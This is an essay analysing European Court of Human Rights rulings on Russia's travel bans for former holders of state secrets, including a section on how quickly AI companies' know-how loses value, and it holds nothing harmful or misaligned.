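If Jing is right, Russia failed an easy test. That would make *Bartik* a very strong ruling, since the ban would have to be plainly useless, not just imperfect, to fail it. Jing reads the case roughly that way, saying the Court found a serious lack of efficacy.

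The classification is hard to reconcile with what the Court wrote. A ban that closes one of several routes is not obviously useless, and by Jing's account the lenient test accepts measures that contribute to their aim gradually or in the long run. By contrast, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2018), which Jing also puts in the lenient category, the Court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to look for unknown threats. A careful terrorist can avoid this by not using a telephone, but the Court did not conclude that bulk interception is therefore pointless. The Court also did not mention any special discretion for states in this field in *Bartik*, *Soltysyak* or *Berkovich*.

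*Bartik* looks more like the cases that Jing puts in the strict category. One of them, *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995), concerned a journal containing a confidential report by the Dutch security service. Copies were already in circulation when the authorities acted. Withdrawing the rest might have slowed the report's spread but could no longer keep it secret, and the Court found that slowing the spread was not enough. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), British courts had stopped newspapers from printing details of a book that was already on sale abroad. These cases are easier than *Bartik* because the secrets were already out, whereas nobody claimed that Mr Bartik's secrets had been disclosed. The Court ruled against his travel ban because he could have leaked them in another way.

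The lack of evidence probably explains the result better than either version of the test. Jing notes that the Russian government gave no facts or statistics to show what the ban achieved, and that Mr Bartik did not try to prove that it achieved little. The judges had to rely on inference, and the side that has to explain itself, here the state, loses in that situation. They begin paragraph 49 by complaining that the government had not indicated how the ban served national security.

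The Court may have meant that a travel ban can never protect secrets in an open society, or only that Russia had failed to explain how this one did. The difference hardly matters for information that can be emailed, because it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that a ban protects it. It matters a great deal when the concern is that someone will use their skills or take a job abroad. The narrower reading is better in those cases, because the Court did not consider those dangers or hear any argument about them.

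The narrower reading also fits how the Court has handled other security cases. *National Security as Exception* (Duroy and Scheinin, 2026) criticises its rulings on bulk data collection as part of a broader turn to proceduralism, meaning a greater focus on whether the authorities followed a proper procedure. The Court's remark about conjecture in *Soltysyak* is also procedural, since it objected that nobody had assessed the risk in his case. A government that did assess the risk, and could show that a particular engineer was about to join a hostile state's missile programme, would be making an argument the Court has not yet answered.

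## How much the age of a secret matters

The Court did not hold in any of the three cases that a secret had become too old to protect. The dates also show that Russia did not lose because the secrets were out of date, even though all twelve men had left their jobs, the bans lasted for years, and Mr Bartik had learned some of what he knew in the Soviet Union.

### What the Court said about sensitivity

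In *Bartik*, the European Court of Human Rights criticised the Russian courts for checking only whether the information was "still sensitive". It did not dispute their answer, but objected that they had not asked whether a ban on private travel was necessary to protect the information or whether a milder measure would have been enough. A ban can fail on both points even if the person learned the secret last week.

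The judges also wrote that nobody had considered whether the ban was "still necessary", which might suggest that it had been necessary when the secrets were newer. But in the next paragraph they point to a different change, the end of Soviet controls on letters and contact with foreigners. Once those controls ended, the ban no longer kept secrets, new or old, in the country.

The dates in *Soltysyak* are the best evidence that the European Court of Human Rights did not rely on the age of the secrets. Mr Soltysyak applied for a passport eleven months after he last had access to secret information. The Court found the ban unnecessary from the end of his employment in 2004, less than six months after his last access. If the judges had relied on age, they would have had to say when the secrets became too old to justify the ban and accept the ban until then, but they did neither. In its short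 summary of *Berkovich*, the Court likewise explains the violation by noting that people can pass on information in many ways without travelling, and it does not mention age.

### Four clocks

An argument about whether a secret is old can mix up four different periods:

- **Time since last access** starts when a person last handles classified material.
- **Formal classification** lasts until an official lowers or removes the secrecy grade.
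- **Real sensitivity** lasts for as long as disclosure would do harm.
- **The length of the ban** is the time for which the person cannot travel.

Russian law counted the length of a travel ban from the date a person last had access to secrets, whatever those secrets were. The judgments give both that date and the end of the ban for five of the twelve men, and for all five the lawful part of the ban lasted five years.

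| Applicant | What he had worked with | Last access | Asked for a passport | Lawful ban ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik | Rocket and space devices | Aug 1996 | Early 1997 | Aug 2001 |
| Soltysyak | Rocket launch data | Dec 2003 | Nov 2004 | Dec 2008 |
| Berkovich | Air-defence weapons | Feb 2004 | July 2005 | Feb 2009 |
| Ilchenko | General Staff material | Feb 2009 | Sept 2010 | Feb 2014 |
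| Yenin | Apparently informants' details | July 2010 | After June 2011 | July 2015 |

Officials could have chosen shorter periods, because the law set five years as a maximum. Mr Yenin asked the Russian courts to cut his ban to two and a half years if they would not lift it, and two military courts refused. In *Berkovich*, the Russian government itself told the European Court of Human Rights that Belarus sets the length of each ban based on the importance of the information and the damage disclosure would do.

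The date of last access is also a poor guide to how old a person's knowledge is. Mr Bartik said his last real access was in 1989, while the government said it was in August 1996. If he was right, most of what he knew was about seven years old when the five years began and about twelve years old when they ended. If the government was right, some of it was recent at the start. The Court did not decide which date was correct, so its ruling cannot have depended on the age of his knowledge.

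Formal classification has a different weakness, which is that material can keep its secrecy grade after it has lost its value. Mr Berkovich's former employer said that the classification of the material he had worked with was not due for review until 2009, and the Moscow City Court noted this when it upheld his ban. But a review date only shows when someone will next check, so the material could have lost its value in 2005 and stayed classified for another four years. The organisation that wants the ban may also influence the grade. Raduga both recommended Mr Bartik's ban and supplied the witness who vouched for the secrecy grade.

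Nobody in these cases seriously measured how sensitive the secrets really were. The Moscow City Court upheld Mr Bartik's ban without the replies it had requested from other design enterprises. Sensitivity must have varied a great deal from one applicant to another. An informant's name probably stays dangerous for as long as someone might want revenge, so five years is probably too short. Launch data matter while the rocket, or a successor based on it, is in service. Mr Burnayev's file on a theft may not have mattered much once the investigation was over, and five years was probably too long for it.

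The length of the ban is the only one of the four periods that the Court clearly held against Russia, and it measures the burden on the person, not the condition of the secret. In *Bartik*, the judges pointed out that the five years came on top of Mr Bartik's whole career at Raduga. In *Soltysyak*, they counted "more than five years" after he left his job, although they had just limited that part of their analysis to the time before 16 December 2008, less than five years after he left. This error made no difference because they had already found that the ban did not protect the secrets. A two-year ban would have burdened Mr Soltysyak less, but it would not have protected the secrets either.

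### Why the applicants could travel while their secrets were fresh

In *Berkovich*, the European Court of Human Rights noticed that Russia was stricter with people who had left secret work than with those still doing it, which suggests that fresh secrets were not its main concern. Vladimir Litavrin, who served in the army until October 2008, took holidays abroad every year from 2004 to 2007 with the consent of his commander and the FSB. When he tried to renew his passport after leaving, officials refused and barred him from travelling until December 2011. Mr Ilchenko's former department did not object to his going abroad after he retired, as long as he went on an official trip arranged by an organisation linked to the defence ministry, so the ban applied only to private trips by people who had already left.

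The judges raised this only in reply to Russia's claim that it was protecting the applicants' safety abroad. A foreign intelligence service would have the most reason to approach or threaten someone with current information. On Russia's reasoning, then, the applicants were in the most danger while they were still employed, which was when they could travel most freely.

A government could respond to this passage by restricting current staff as well. That would remove the inconsistency, but it would not answer the Court's main objection, since an employee can email a document they read this morning as easily as one they read five years ago. The judges also did not approve a ban on people who learned secrets recently. They began with "If the stated purpose" and considered what Russia would have done if it had meant what it said, without accepting Russia's premise themselves.

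A better explanation for the pattern, though Russia did not offer it, may be that the state relaxed the ban whenever it had some other hold over the traveller. A serving officer has a salary to lose and a superior who knows his travel dates, so he has more reason than a retired officer to come home and keep quiet. This would also explain why Mr Ilchenko could have gone on official trips. Such a policy would be more sensible than the one the Court criticised, but it would depend on how much control the state has over a person rather than how recently they saw a document, and it would have little to do with keeping the traveller safe.

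### What age can do in an argument

A secret's age is a stronger argument against a travel ban than its recency is for one. If the secret has lost its value, the ban no longer protects anything, which would be a good reason to lift it even if travel was once a real danger. If the secret is recent, there is something worth protecting, but the government still has to show that the ban protects it.

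So Russia could not have justified its ban by proving that every secret was new. Age matters when a travel restriction does have a real connection to the danger, for example when an engineer is about to join a foreign weapons programme. The age of the engineer's knowledge should then help decide how long the restriction lasts. The Court requires a restriction to remain justified "in the light of the evolving circumstances". A secret losing its value seems an obvious example of such a change, though the Court has not yet ruled on a case like that. Russia's Constitutional Court had also told officials to consider how confidential the information still was, along with other circumstances.

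Most applicants would still find it hard to win by arguing that their secrets were old. Mr Bartik would have had to show that the technical details in his workbooks no longer mattered, without disclosing them and against the word of the agency that held the documents. It was much easier to point out that he could have passed on the information by telephone, because that argument did not depend on what the workbooks contained.

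### How quickly does AI know-how date?

A five-year rule looks very long in AI, where companies replace their best models several times a year. Nobody has directly measured how long an AI company's technical secrets last. The closest regular measurements compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models using an index that combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

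A five-year ban would last fifteen times as long as the average lag of four months. Suppose a researcher left a leading company on 1 January 2026 and came under a ban of the Russian kind. If the average lag held, by early May 2026 anyone could download a model roughly as good as the best one from her last day at work, but she would have to stay in the country until January 2031.

The multiple depends on how the lag is measured. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as having caught up if it could be as good, given statistical uncertainty. When they required a higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, also includes newer, longer estimates. It gives about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, published in September 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities, published in October. AISI,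 the British government's AI Security Institute, also published its first estimate for cyber capabilities in 2026. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| What the estimate covers | Lag in months | Length of a 60-month ban as a multiple of the lag |
|---|---|---|
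| General capability, October 2025 | 3 | 20 |
| General capability, May 2026 | 4 | 15 |
| General capability, May 2026, stricter test | 6 | 10 |
| Cyber, British estimate, 2026 | 4–7 | 9–15 |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 | 9 |
| Cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 | 9–10 |

Even the longer estimates may be too short. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that companies sometimes hold back their most capable closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate, although its data were imperfect. If the four-month estimate were doubled, the ban would still be more than seven times as long as the lag.

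### Why the lag is not the life of a secret

These figures measure how long other developers take to match what a model can do. But a researcher who goes abroad takes algorithmic know-how, the knowledge of how to train and improve such models. Other developers can match a model without ever learning how its makers built it.

One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities, but its developers do not learn the original training methods. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that open-weight models probably relied on distillation a good deal. Open-weight models' algorithms are therefore further behind than their capabilities suggest, and a training method could remain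 secret and valuable long after an open model has matched the first system that used it.

A secret can also lose its value sooner than the lag suggests, because rivals may discover it themselves. Buck and Anders recount that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before Google DeepMind published them. A travel ban on a DeepMind researcher would not have kept that knowledge from those two companies.

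The same essay makes one of the few attempts to quantify inside knowledge, with a median guess that working inside a leading AI company is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. A 60-month ban is 24 times as long. However, this is a personal guess by someone who already hears a lot from company staff, and it concerns information useful for making AI safe, which may be quite different from what a rival company would want. The essay also mentions a longer delay, one of the longest it gives. OpenAI kept o1, an early model that worked through problems in long chains of reasoning, secret for about ten months. The general approach behind o1 is now fairly well known, but a company can reveal a new model without revealing exactly how the model was trained.

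Another way to judge the age of know-how is by how quickly better methods replace it. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued throughout a five-year ban, there would be 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 halvings. By the end of the ban, someone who knew only the methods from its start would need about 180 times (2^7.5) as much computing power as someone with the newest ones.

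By that measure, someone with only five-year-old know-how would be at a serious disadvantage. But new methods often build on old ones instead of replacing them. Most leading language models still use versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. If Google had kept it secret, the design would probably have been worth stealing for much longer than five years. An average rate of progress cannot show whether a particular researcher knows something like the transformer or a minor trick that will be obsolete within months.

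It also matters why the know-how is sensitive. If the concern is that a rival might catch up, the know-how loses value as the rival finds better methods, but know-how that would help someone build a dangerous system does not become harmless when better methods appear. Even then, a short delay can be useful. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for cyber defenders, who can use the most capable closed models to strengthen their systems before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A government could therefore argue that a few months of secrecy are worth protecting. It would need much better evidence to justify five years, since the measured lags suggest that comparable capabilities would be freely available for most of that time.

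### If frontier development stopped

All of these estimates come from a period when developers kept improving their models. The estimates could change considerably if development stopped. Nobody has measured how long AI know-how lasts in that case, so the argument that follows is inference.

If governments agreed to halt the development of more capable models everywhere and enforced the agreement, new methods would appear more slowly or not at all. What a researcher knew when the agreement began might still be close to the best available knowledge five years later. That knowledge might also be more dangerous than before, because anyone who wanted to break the agreement in secret would need people who knew how to build the next model. Dividing 60 months by a four-month lag would no longer be a useful way to estimate how long the knowledge stayed sensitive.

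How long a halt to AI development would keep the leading companies' know-how valuable depends on who stops. If only those companies stopped, the developers of open models could continue, and at the recent pace they would catch up within months. The leaders' know-how would then become outdated about as quickly as it does now. It would stay valuable for years only if the halt also bound the developers behind them.

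Some of the know-how would fade even then. The nuclear weapons designers described earlier relied on judgement built up through practice, and AI researchers who could not train large models for five years would presumably lose some of theirs. They would be more likely to remember an insight that fits on one page.

Faster progress could also make secrets last longer. Buck and Anders suggest that if a company's own AI systems gave it a large lead in research, it would face less pressure to release its models and could become more secretive. Outsiders might then take longer to learn about its methods, even as the company replaced them more quickly.

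A worldwide halt would help a government show a court that a researcher's knowledge was still sensitive. The government would still have to explain how keeping the researcher in the country protected that knowledge, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation can convey some algorithmic insights. The government would also have trouble saying when the ban would end. If the knowledge stayed dangerous throughout the halt, a ban tied to its sensitivity could last for decades and harm the researcher far more than the five years the Court criticised in *Bartik*.

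## Individual assessment and less restrictive measures

In *Berkovich*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a restriction on leaving a country must be justified and proportionate "from the outset and throughout its duration". Russia's ban failed this test because officials applied it to a whole class of people without examining whether it was justified in each person's case.

### What officials have to find out

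The Court had already applied this rule to debtors and convicted offenders. In *Berkovich* it cited a case about two Russians with suspended three-year prison sentences, Aleksey Vlasov for smuggling and Mikhail Benyash for extortion. Officials had refused them travel passports. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Vlasov and Benyash v. Russia* (2016) that a conviction alone could not justify this. The two judgments together require officials to establish:

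- what this particular person knows or has done
- why they want to travel, and what staying would cost them
- what concrete evidence there is of the danger that the ban is meant to prevent
- whether that danger still exists as the ban continues.

A court must then be able to review all of this, including whether the ban is proportionate, and not just whether officials followed the procedure.

A traveller does not need a good reason to leave the country. The UN Human Rights Committee's comment on freedom of movement says that the right to leave may not depend on any specific purpose, and Mr Ilchenko won his case although he only wanted a holiday. The traveller's case is still stronger with a compelling reason and weaker with a suspicious one, such as a job with a foreign missile programme.

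Officials also have to give their reasons when they impose a ban. The Russian government told the Court that Mr Vlasov had two smuggling convictions and might reoffend if he could cross the border. This was a sensible argument, but no Russian official or judge had made it when refusing him a passport, and the Court would not speculate about whether it could have justified the ban. Mr Benyash had to report to the probation authority twice a month, and nobody had explained why a short trip would prevent this.

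The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 to the Convention* (2025) notes that when speed matters, officials may impose a preventive measure first, provided they then gather the relevant information. Reviews of such a measure have no fixed timetable. The Court has accepted reviews every thirty days for a ban that lasted about three months, and three reviews in about two years for another, but it found one review in several years insufficient.

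The Court would probably have ruled against Russia's ban even if Russia had assessed each person individually, because an assessment could not have established the missing connection between travelling abroad and disclosing secrets. Individual assessment matters most when the trip itself creates the danger, for example when an engineer is leaving to work for a foreign army.

A government could object that individual bans reveal who knows the most important secrets, whereas a blanket ban hides those people among thousands of others. It could also object that it cannot predict who will betray a secret. Both objections have some force, but the second is an odd reason to restrict everyone. The Court's approach requires officials to let a person leave the country if they have no concrete sign of danger, so they will sometimes let someone leave who then betrays a secret.

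### Mr Boldyrev and his parents

In Igor Boldyrev's case, officials did not have to consider his personal circumstances at all. His parents, who had no other son, were retired and disabled and lived in the Estonian capital, Tallinn. By 2007 both were in their late seventies. While serving in the Russian army from February 1987 to February 2007, he visited them more than ten times and reported each trip to his superior beforehand.

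In November 2007, nine months after leaving the army, he applied for a travel passport and enclosed medical certificates showing that his parents were in poor health. The Federal Migration Service refused and barred him from leaving Russia until 22 January 2012. He challenged the ban in court, but on 24 April 2008 the Moscow City Court upheld it and held that his parents' health was "of no legal significance". The Supreme Court agreed two months later.

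His mother died in Tallinn on 9 November 2009. He tried to get a passport for the funeral, but the authorities did not reply. He first received one in 2012.

The European Court of Human Rights said that the "human cost" of the Russian approach was particularly high in his case. It held that the authorities should have examined his request with special care because of the strong humanitarian reasons for it. They already had plenty of relevant evidence, since he had made the same journey repeatedly while he had access to secrets, and nobody claimed that any of those visits had caused harm.

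Russian officials could make exceptions quickly. On 27 April 2017 an attacker threw green dye in the face of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, burning his right eye. On 3 May he asked to go to Spain for surgery. Officials had previously refused him a travel document, but they issued a passport on humanitarian grounds the next day, according to the European Court of Human Rights. His case did not concern state secrets, but it shows that nothing practical prevented a quick answer to Mr Boldyrev.

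Under the exceptions Russia introduced in 2024, Mr Boldyrev could probably have attended his mother's funeral. It is less clear whether he could have visited her while she was alive. Such exceptions make a ban less cruel but leave it in place for everyone else without any assessment of the danger.

### Judgment 14-P and why it changed little

Before the ruling in *Berkovich*, Russia's Constitutional Court had also called for individual assessment. It rejected Mr Ilchenko's challenge to the statutes in judgment 14-P of 7 June 2012, but held that past access to secrets could not be the only basis for a ban. In every case, officials had to check what specific information the person had seen, how confidential it was, including when they asked to travel, and what the trip was for. They also had to consider any other circumstances that affected whether the restriction was necessary.

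Mr Ilchenko's case shows why such instructions were needed. *Ilchenko v. Russia* (2012), a statement of facts that the European Court of Human Rights prepared before the judgment, records that in March 2011 a Moscow district court reviewed his former department's decision to allow him official trips but not private ones. The district court rejected his complaint, finding that the competent authority had made the decision, without addressing the obvious question of why a holiday was more dangerous than an official trip.

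Little changed in the Russian courts after June 2012. Between September 2012 and October 2013, they ruled twice on complaints by each of four of the other *Berkovich* applicants, all men, and rejected the complaints every time. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Russian courts had still checked only whether officials had followed the procedure.

The FSB office in Krasnodar issued one of these bans ten months after judgment 14-P, barring Mr Burnayev from private travel abroad until May 2016. Its decision identified the information, a file about a theft in Russia, but did not explain why a former investigator who had read it should stay in the country for another three years.

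The Constitutional Court probably achieved so little because it left the statutes in place. Officials could still cite a law that allowed a ban based on past access and a signed contract, and judges were used to treating that as sufficient. The criteria also covered only the information and the trip. They did not expressly require officials to consider whether keeping the person in Russia would prevent a disclosure, so an official could have applied them carefully and still banned someone with recent, highly confidential knowledge from taking a holiday.

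### A commission that was no remedy

The Russian government argued before the Court that the applicants should first have complained to the Interagency Commission for the Protection of State Secrets. If that had been an effective remedy, the Court could have rejected their cases because they had not used it.

In *Soltysyak*, the European Court of Human Rights found that a complaint to the commission was only a request that it use its supervisory powers if it saw fit. Mr Soltysyak had no right to make it act. He would not have been a party to the proceedings, which were between the commission and the officials concerned, and would only have learned the result. Russian law also let him go directly to the courts, which he did.

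The Moscow City Court found in Mr Berkovich's case that the government had also disbanded the commission on 21 March 2005, seven weeks before Mr Soltysyak received his refusal. So the government faulted him for not petitioning a commission that apparently no longer existed.

### Other reasons for keeping people in a country

States also restrict travel to make people serve in the army, stand trial or pay debts. In *Khlyustov v. Russia* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed many of these restrictions. The table includes some of them, along with cases from the guide.

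| Reason | Case | Restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding military service | *Peltonen v. Finland* (1995) | No ten-year passport for a man who had moved to Sweden | Accepted |
| Bankruptcy | *Luordo v. Italy* (2003) | No moving away from home until the proceedings ended | Violation |
| Risk of child abduction | *Diamante and Pelliccioni v. San Marino* (2011) | Six-month ban on taking a child abroad | Accepted |
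| Breach of another state's immigration rules | *Stamose v. Bulgaria* (2012) | Two-year ban on travel to every country | Violation |
| Unpaid private debt | *Khlyustov v. Russia* (2013) | Repeated six-month travel bans | Violation |
| Criminal proceedings | *Popoviciu v. Romania* (2016) | Travel ban of about three months | Accepted |
| Criminal conviction | *Vlasov and Benyash v. Russia* (2016) | No passport during a suspended sentence | Violation |

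In the three accepted cases, going abroad could itself defeat the state's aim. A man who stays abroad avoids military service, a suspect may miss the trial, and a parent may take a child out of reach of the courts. A holiday in Greece does not by itself reveal a secret. The Russian government cited *Peltonen*, the military service case, in *Berkovich*, but this difference counts against the government. Finnish law also allowed exemptions on particular grounds. The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints until the late 1990s, decided *Peltonen*.

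*Popoviciu* is the most useful model of an acceptable ban. The European Court of Human Rights' guide lists what counted in Romania's favour: the proceedings were complex, the courts considered Mr Popoviciu's arguments, and the ban was short and reviewed every thirty days. In a Polish case, the Court did not accept that complexity could justify a travel ban throughout the criminal proceedings. The bankruptcy restrictions in *Luordo* and similar Italian cases applied automatically and lasted between thirteen and more than twenty-four years.

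A travel ban imposed for a plausible reason can become automatic, as Vyacheslav Khlyustov's did. In April 2003 a Moscow court ordered him to repay 362,268 roubles to a man who had advanced him money to build a house. On 24 January 2004 border officials stopped him from boarding a flight to Egypt, where he had booked a holiday. He said nobody had told him about a ban. Bailiffs kept renewing it, each time on the ground that he had not paid voluntarily, and it ended only in December 2005.

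The government told the European Court of Human Rights that Mr Khlyustov had tried to hide property from the bailiffs, and a Moscow court had indeed annulled the sale of his car to his wife. But the bailiffs had not relied on this when they first imposed the ban, and they never explained how keeping him in Russia would help recover the money. The European Court found a violation and awarded him EUR 2,000 for distress. His case also shows that the weak response to judgment 14-P had a precedent. Russia's Constitutional Court had said in February 2005 that such bans must depend on the specific facts, but judges approved two of the renewals that summer without assessing whether they were proportionate.

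About 60 per cent of the debt remained unpaid when the ban ended. The bailiffs then turned to his employer to collect the rest, and he appears to have paid it by July 2010. The Court did not rely on this, and one case cannot prove that the ban was useless, but a milder measure was clearly available.

### Milder ways to protect a secret

Under the UN Committee's "least intrusive" test, a milder measure counts as an alternative to a ban only if it protects the secret reasonably well, though not necessarily perfectly. A milder measure could easily match Russia's ban, because the ban did so little to stop people from passing on information.

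The most obvious alternative to a travel ban is a duty of secrecy backed by prosecution. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), which the Court cited in *Soltysyak*, a Greek air force officer had received a suspended prison sentence for giving a private company a technical study on guided missiles. The Court found that the conviction did not violate his freedom of expression. A duty of secrecy covers much more than a travel ban does because it applies to letters, calls and conversations at home as well as abroad. Its weakness is that prosecution comes after the damage and may not reach someone who has left for good.

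Officials can also debrief people when they leave secret work and after trips that carry some risk, reminding them of their duties and asking whether anyone has offered them money or threatened them. Debriefing would help a loyal person who is under pressure and wants to report it, but would do little against someone who has decided to sell secrets and is willing to lie.

Reporting trips in advance would let officials warn the traveller about known dangers at the destination. Mr Boldyrev had reported his trips in this way while he was serving, and Russia did not explain why he could not have kept doing so after he retired. He no longer had a superior to report to, but he could have written to the migration service that refused him a passport.

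The United States goes further for people who currently hold a security clearance. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in June 2017, requires them to submit an itinerary before private foreign travel and generally to get their agency's approval. The agency can refuse if the trip poses an unacceptable risk. Someone who goes anyway may lose their clearance and, in many cases, their job. The directive does not ban former holders from traveling, but they remain bound by their secrecy agreements.

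The American approach is almost the reverse of the Russian practice, which gave serving staff permission to travel abroad and then barred them from going after they left their jobs. It is easier to defend, because a current employee can regain full freedom to travel by giving up access to secrets. It still goes further than a duty to report, so a European state with the same rule would have to justify it.

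A state can also restrict certain destinations. Denmark made it a crime to enter or stay without permission in designated areas where a terrorist organisation was fighting. In *Mørck Jensen v. Denmark* (2022), the Court found no violation in the conviction of a man who had gone to such an area in Syria. The Court's guide notes that the law exempted people performing public functions, that he could have obtained permission for a worthwhile purpose, and that the authorities kept the situation in the areas under review.

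A list of countries whose intelligence services recruit aggressively would be harder to defend, since it could cover much more territory and there might be no war. It also wouldn't have helped everyone in these cases. Estonia joined NATO in 2004, so a Russian list might well have included it, in which case Mr Boldyrev would still have needed an exception to see his parents. But a limited list leaves other journeys open, and the guide says that a passport refusal is less serious for someone who can visit some countries with an identity card, citing the recent Belgian case of *Cimpaka Kapeta*, about the man with a terrorism conviction.

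These alternatives protect secret facts at least as well as Russia's ban did. They are weaker when someone is about to take a sensitive job abroad, because a duty of secrecy does not stop that person from using their skills. A rule against working for particular foreign employers would address that danger and still allow holidays and family visits. But someone could claim to be going on holiday and then start the job, so the state might sometimes need to stop a person from leaving. Its case would be much stronger with a signed contract than with evidence only that the person once had access to secrets.

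### How a court can review a secret assessment

Evidence about a particular person may be secret. For example, an informant might report that a retired officer has been meeting a foreign recruiter, and telling the officer about the report could endanger the informant. A court must see the report to judge whether it justifies a ban, but the officer cannot easily answer the accusation without knowing what it is.

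Courts can do much of this review without secret evidence. A judge can ask in open court how a travel ban would stop someone from sending secrets by email, whether officials considered reporting or debriefing, and why they allowed earlier trips. The Russian courts could have considered all of these questions, as well as Mr Boldyrev's medical certificates, without any secret information about weapons.

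The Court looks at how the national courts handled the remaining evidence. In *Pagerie v. France* (2023), the authorities had relied partly on intelligence reports to confine a man to his municipality after terrorist attacks. He had to stay at home at night and report to the police three times a day for more than thirteen months. The Court accepted these severe restrictions. According to the Court's guide, it considered whether he had a lawyer, a real opportunity to learn the allegations against him, and a court that examined his arguments. The authorities had also reassessed the measures eight times.

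These safeguards also matter when a state refuses someone a passport, since the guide cites *Cimpaka Kapeta*, a passport case, on the same issue. *Domenjoud v. France*, the case about activists under curfew, shows that a court can distinguish between individuals even when some of the evidence is confidential. The Court accepted the reasons for one man's curfew but found that another's radical political views were not enough to show that he would cause disorder.

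Courts can also read the secret file without showing it to the person concerned. In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), a defence official lost his security clearance because of classified information he was not allowed to see. The Strasbourg Court found no violation of his right to a fair hearing, partly because the Czech courts had full access to the documents and could decide whether they justified the decision. Seven of the seventeen judges disagreed. Being barred from leaving the country is a more serious loss than losing a clearance, which was the issue in *Regner*.

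This solution depends heavily on the judge. The person concerned may be the only one who knows that the man he met was a cousin and not a recruiter, and he cannot say so if nobody tells him that the allegation concerns that meeting. The authorities should therefore disclose at least the substance of the allegation if they can do so without exposing a source. If they cannot, the judge can still check whether the assessment concerns this person, whether officials wrote it before they refused the passport, and whether anyone has updated it since.

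## Whether a person can sign the right away

Russia also argued that these men had agreed to the ban, a point that did not depend on whether any of them was dangerous. In *Berkovich*, its government told the European Court of Human Rights that the applicants had gained access to secrets through their jobs, had voluntarily accepted a temporary restriction on travel and had received a pay rise in return, so they should keep to their contracts. This is more persuasive than Russia's arguments about kidnappers, because most people think that an adult who takes money for a promise should keep it.

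### What the applicants had signed

The argument barely applied to Mr Bartik. His last undertaking, from 1994, did not restrict travel. His 1989 undertaking did, but in it he declared only that he had "been informed" of a ban, and a person can know about a rule without agreeing to it. The European Court of Human Rights did not think the lack of a travel clause in the 1994 undertaking made the ban unlawful, but it counted the omission against Russia when it assessed whether the ban was proportionate.

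Russia had better facts in *Soltysyak* than in *Bartik* and used them to distinguish the two cases. Mr Soltysyak was an officer who received 20 per cent more pay and had signed a standard-form contract accepting a temporary restriction that "may affect" certain rights. Mr Bartik was a civilian scientist who had signed no such contract. The European Court of Human Rights described the wording in Mr Soltysyak's contract as acknowledging the possibility of a restriction.

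The *Berkovich* applicants had also signed standard forms, which they said gave no duration for the ban. Mr Berkovich's own form seems to have been clearer than most. According to his account in an earlier summary of his case by the European Court of Human Rights, he signed an undertaking in December 1997 that listed every restriction he would face after leaving. One was a five-year travel ban counted from his last access to secrets, so he could have worked out roughly when it would end.

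It also matters when people signed. For four of the men, the Court's documents give the date of a form that mentioned travel:

| Applicant | Started work or service | Signed | What the form provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik | 1977 | May 1989 | He had "been informed" of a ban |
| Soltysyak | 1983 | Sept 1999 | A temporary restriction on his rights |
| Berkovich | 1973 | Dec 1997 | Five years from last access, by his account |
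| Ilchenko | 1985 | Dec 2004 | Up to five years |

All four signed these forms about twelve years or more after they started. Some may have signed similar forms earlier, but a man who refuses to sign after sixteen years of service risks his career, while a new recruit can look for another job.

Russia's argument fits Mr Garkusha best. He joined the FSB in 2009, at 21 or 22, when the travel ban had been in the exit law for almost thirteen years. If any of the applicants freely chose secret work knowing about the ban, he probably did. The Court did not consider his case separately, and he won along with the others.

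### Was the pay rise a price for the ban?

Mr Soltysyak told the European Court of Human Rights that a 20 per cent pay rise did not adequately compensate him for five years in which he could not visit his closest relatives. This argument was risky because it implies that a larger sum might have been enough. The *Berkovich* applicants made the better argument that the extra money was a bonus for having clearance to handle secrets and stopped when they left, which was when the ban began to matter. The Court agreed that the bonus paid for extra responsibility at work and did not compensate them for being unable to travel later.

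The timing alone does not prove this, because an employer can pay in advance for a burden that comes later. Someone who received a 20 per cent bonus for ten years would have collected two years' salary. But Russia would have had to show that some of the money was for the travel ban, for example that the bonus would have been smaller without it. Nothing in the judgments suggests that. An employee also could not easily have put a price on the ban without knowing how long it would last.

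### The Court's rules on giving up a right

People can give up some Convention rights, and the Court has developed its rules on this mostly in criminal cases. A suspect may decide to do without a lawyer, for instance. The European Court of Human Rights' *Waiver of the guarantees of a fair trial*, another summary by its staff, lists the conditions for a valid waiver:

- It must be voluntary and unequivocal.
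- The person must know what they are giving up and be able to foresee the consequences.
- There must be safeguards in proportion to the importance of the right.
- It must not conflict with an important public interest.

The Court has said that a suspect's signature under the pre-printed words "No lawyer sought" is of questionable value without other safeguards. A standard form can be valid, but somebody has to make sure that the person signing understands it and has a real choice.

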